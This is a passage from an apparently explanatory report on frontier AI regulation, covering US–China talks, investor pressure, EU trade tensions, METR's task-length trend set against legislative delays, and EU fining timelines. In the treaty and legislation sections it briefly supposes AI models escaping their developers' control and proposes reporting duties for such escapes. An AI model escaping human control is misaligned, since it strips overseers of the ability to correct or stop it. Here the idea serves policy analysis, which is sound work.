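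An agreement between the United States and China would largely remove the dilemma, but their talks so far have produced little that is binding. Both governments signed the declaration of the first AI safety summit, held in Britain in 2023. Their officials held a first round of talks on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In February 2025 the United States refused to sign the declaration of the Paris summit. Later that year the United Nations General Assembly set up a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI, and China has promoted its own World AI Cooperation Organization. None of these arrangements allows one country to inspect another's frontier models.

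Inspection would be the hardest part of a treaty, because each side would fear that the other was stealing its secrets or hiding a model. A more modest agreement might be possible, because neither government wants a model that its own developers can't control. They could promise to warn each other when one escapes, without revealing how the model works.

### The money riding on AI

Governments may also hesitate because so much investment depends on optimism about AI. The economist Jason Furman calculated that spending on information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of American economic growth in the first half of 2025. A few technology companies make up about a third of the value of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, so a fall in their shares would hurt millions of people's pensions. A president who expects to take the blame for a recession has a reason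 to avoid frightening investors.

Furman's figure exaggerates the dependence. Much of the equipment comes from abroad, so buying it adds less to American output than to American spending. Without the boom, lower interest rates would probably have helped other industries grow. Investors also care mainly about whether AI will make money, and an incident report or an audit costs a tiny fraction of what a developer spends on data centres. But officials would probably hesitate to order the withdrawal of a leading model if they expected the stock market to fall the next day. Economic dependence may therefore weaken enforcement more than it prevents legislation.

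Investors can also push for more caution. Anthropic recently sold shares to the public for the first time, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A listed company must tell shareholders about serious risks to the business, and shareholders can sue if it misleads them. This gives the company another reason to describe its safety work accurately.

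European governments receive less of the economic gain from AI, but they face pressure from Washington. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American technology companies. A large fine on OpenAI or Anthropic could therefore lead to tariffs that reduce European carmakers' sales in America. The European Commission handles both trade and AI, so it has to consider the effects on both.

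### Laws that wait while models improve

METR measures AI progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete, based on how long those tasks take skilled people. A model's "time horizon" is the task length at which it succeeds about half the time. Time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

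If that rate continues, the time horizon grows over t months by a factor of

2^(t / 3.6)

New York took about 18 months to put its RAISE Act into effect. If the length of tasks that AI models can complete doubles five times in that period, it grows 32-fold. The best public models can now complete tasks of up to 27 hours, so after 18 months they could complete tasks of about 860 hours, or roughly five months of full-time work. The table compares three laws and also shows a slower rate of one doubling every seven months, which is close to the average for software tasks from 2019 to 2025.

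| Law and delay | Length of delay | Growth if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, from signature to effect | 3 months | 1.8-fold | 1.3-fold |
| New York's RAISE Act, from the legislature's vote to effect | About 18 months | 32-fold | 6-fold |
| EU AI Act, from entry into force to the power to fine frontier developers | 24 months | About 100-fold | 11-fold |

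Small errors in the doubling time matter a lot over such periods. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) changed how METR's method treats uncertain estimates of how long tasks take humans, and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10%. If the doubling time is off by up to 10% either way, the 32-fold increase could be anywhere from about 23-fold to 47-fold. The horizons themselves are much less certain and could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

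METR's estimates of how long a task AI models can complete are uncertain, partly because it has had few very long tasks to test them on. In March, METR researcher Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that one model's horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR has since added longer tasks.

It is also unclear how far success on these tasks carries over to other work. Most are software tasks with answers that a computer can check. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models did worse than people at judging philosophical arguments. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's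 and 41 times as long as Google's. He tested other people's projections, not METR's own measurements, but the gap is a good reason not to expect models to do five months of ordinary office work by mid-2028.

A model that can work alone on tasks 32 times as long could attempt a more complicated cyberattack, but it is not necessarily 32 times as dangerous, because the risk also depends on its safeguards, who uses it and how well the targets protect themselves. Even with the slower doubling time, legislators who vote on a law that takes effect 18 months later are making rules for models considerably more capable than any they have seen.

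Rapid AI progress is a better argument for flexible laws that take effect quickly than for waiting. A duty to report when a model escapes and a regulator's power to inspect models both remain useful as models improve. Legislators could also have the simplest duties start within weeks and give companies longer to prepare for audits.

### Few forecasts, and a rough substitute

There seem to be no good public forecasts, from prediction platforms or expert surveys, of when a government will first impose a major fine under a frontier AI law or adopt a much stricter law. Such a forecast would need precise wording. The answer to "Will the EU fine an AI company by 2028?" could be yes because of a data protection fine unrelated to frontier safety. A useful question would specify a fine under Article 101 of the AI Act, a minimum amount, a deadline, and whether a fine under appeal counts.

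The Commission's record with two other recent laws gives a rough idea of how soon it might fine an AI company. It opened proceedings against Apple and Meta under the Digital Markets Act in March 2024, and 13 months later it fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million. Under the Digital Services Act, it took almost two years to fine X €120 million. If the Commission opened proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic in January 2027 and kept to the same pace, it would issue a fine between early 2028 and early 2029. This estimate is probably too optimistic, because it uses only cases that ended in a fine, and the Commission has left others open for longer or closed them without a fine.
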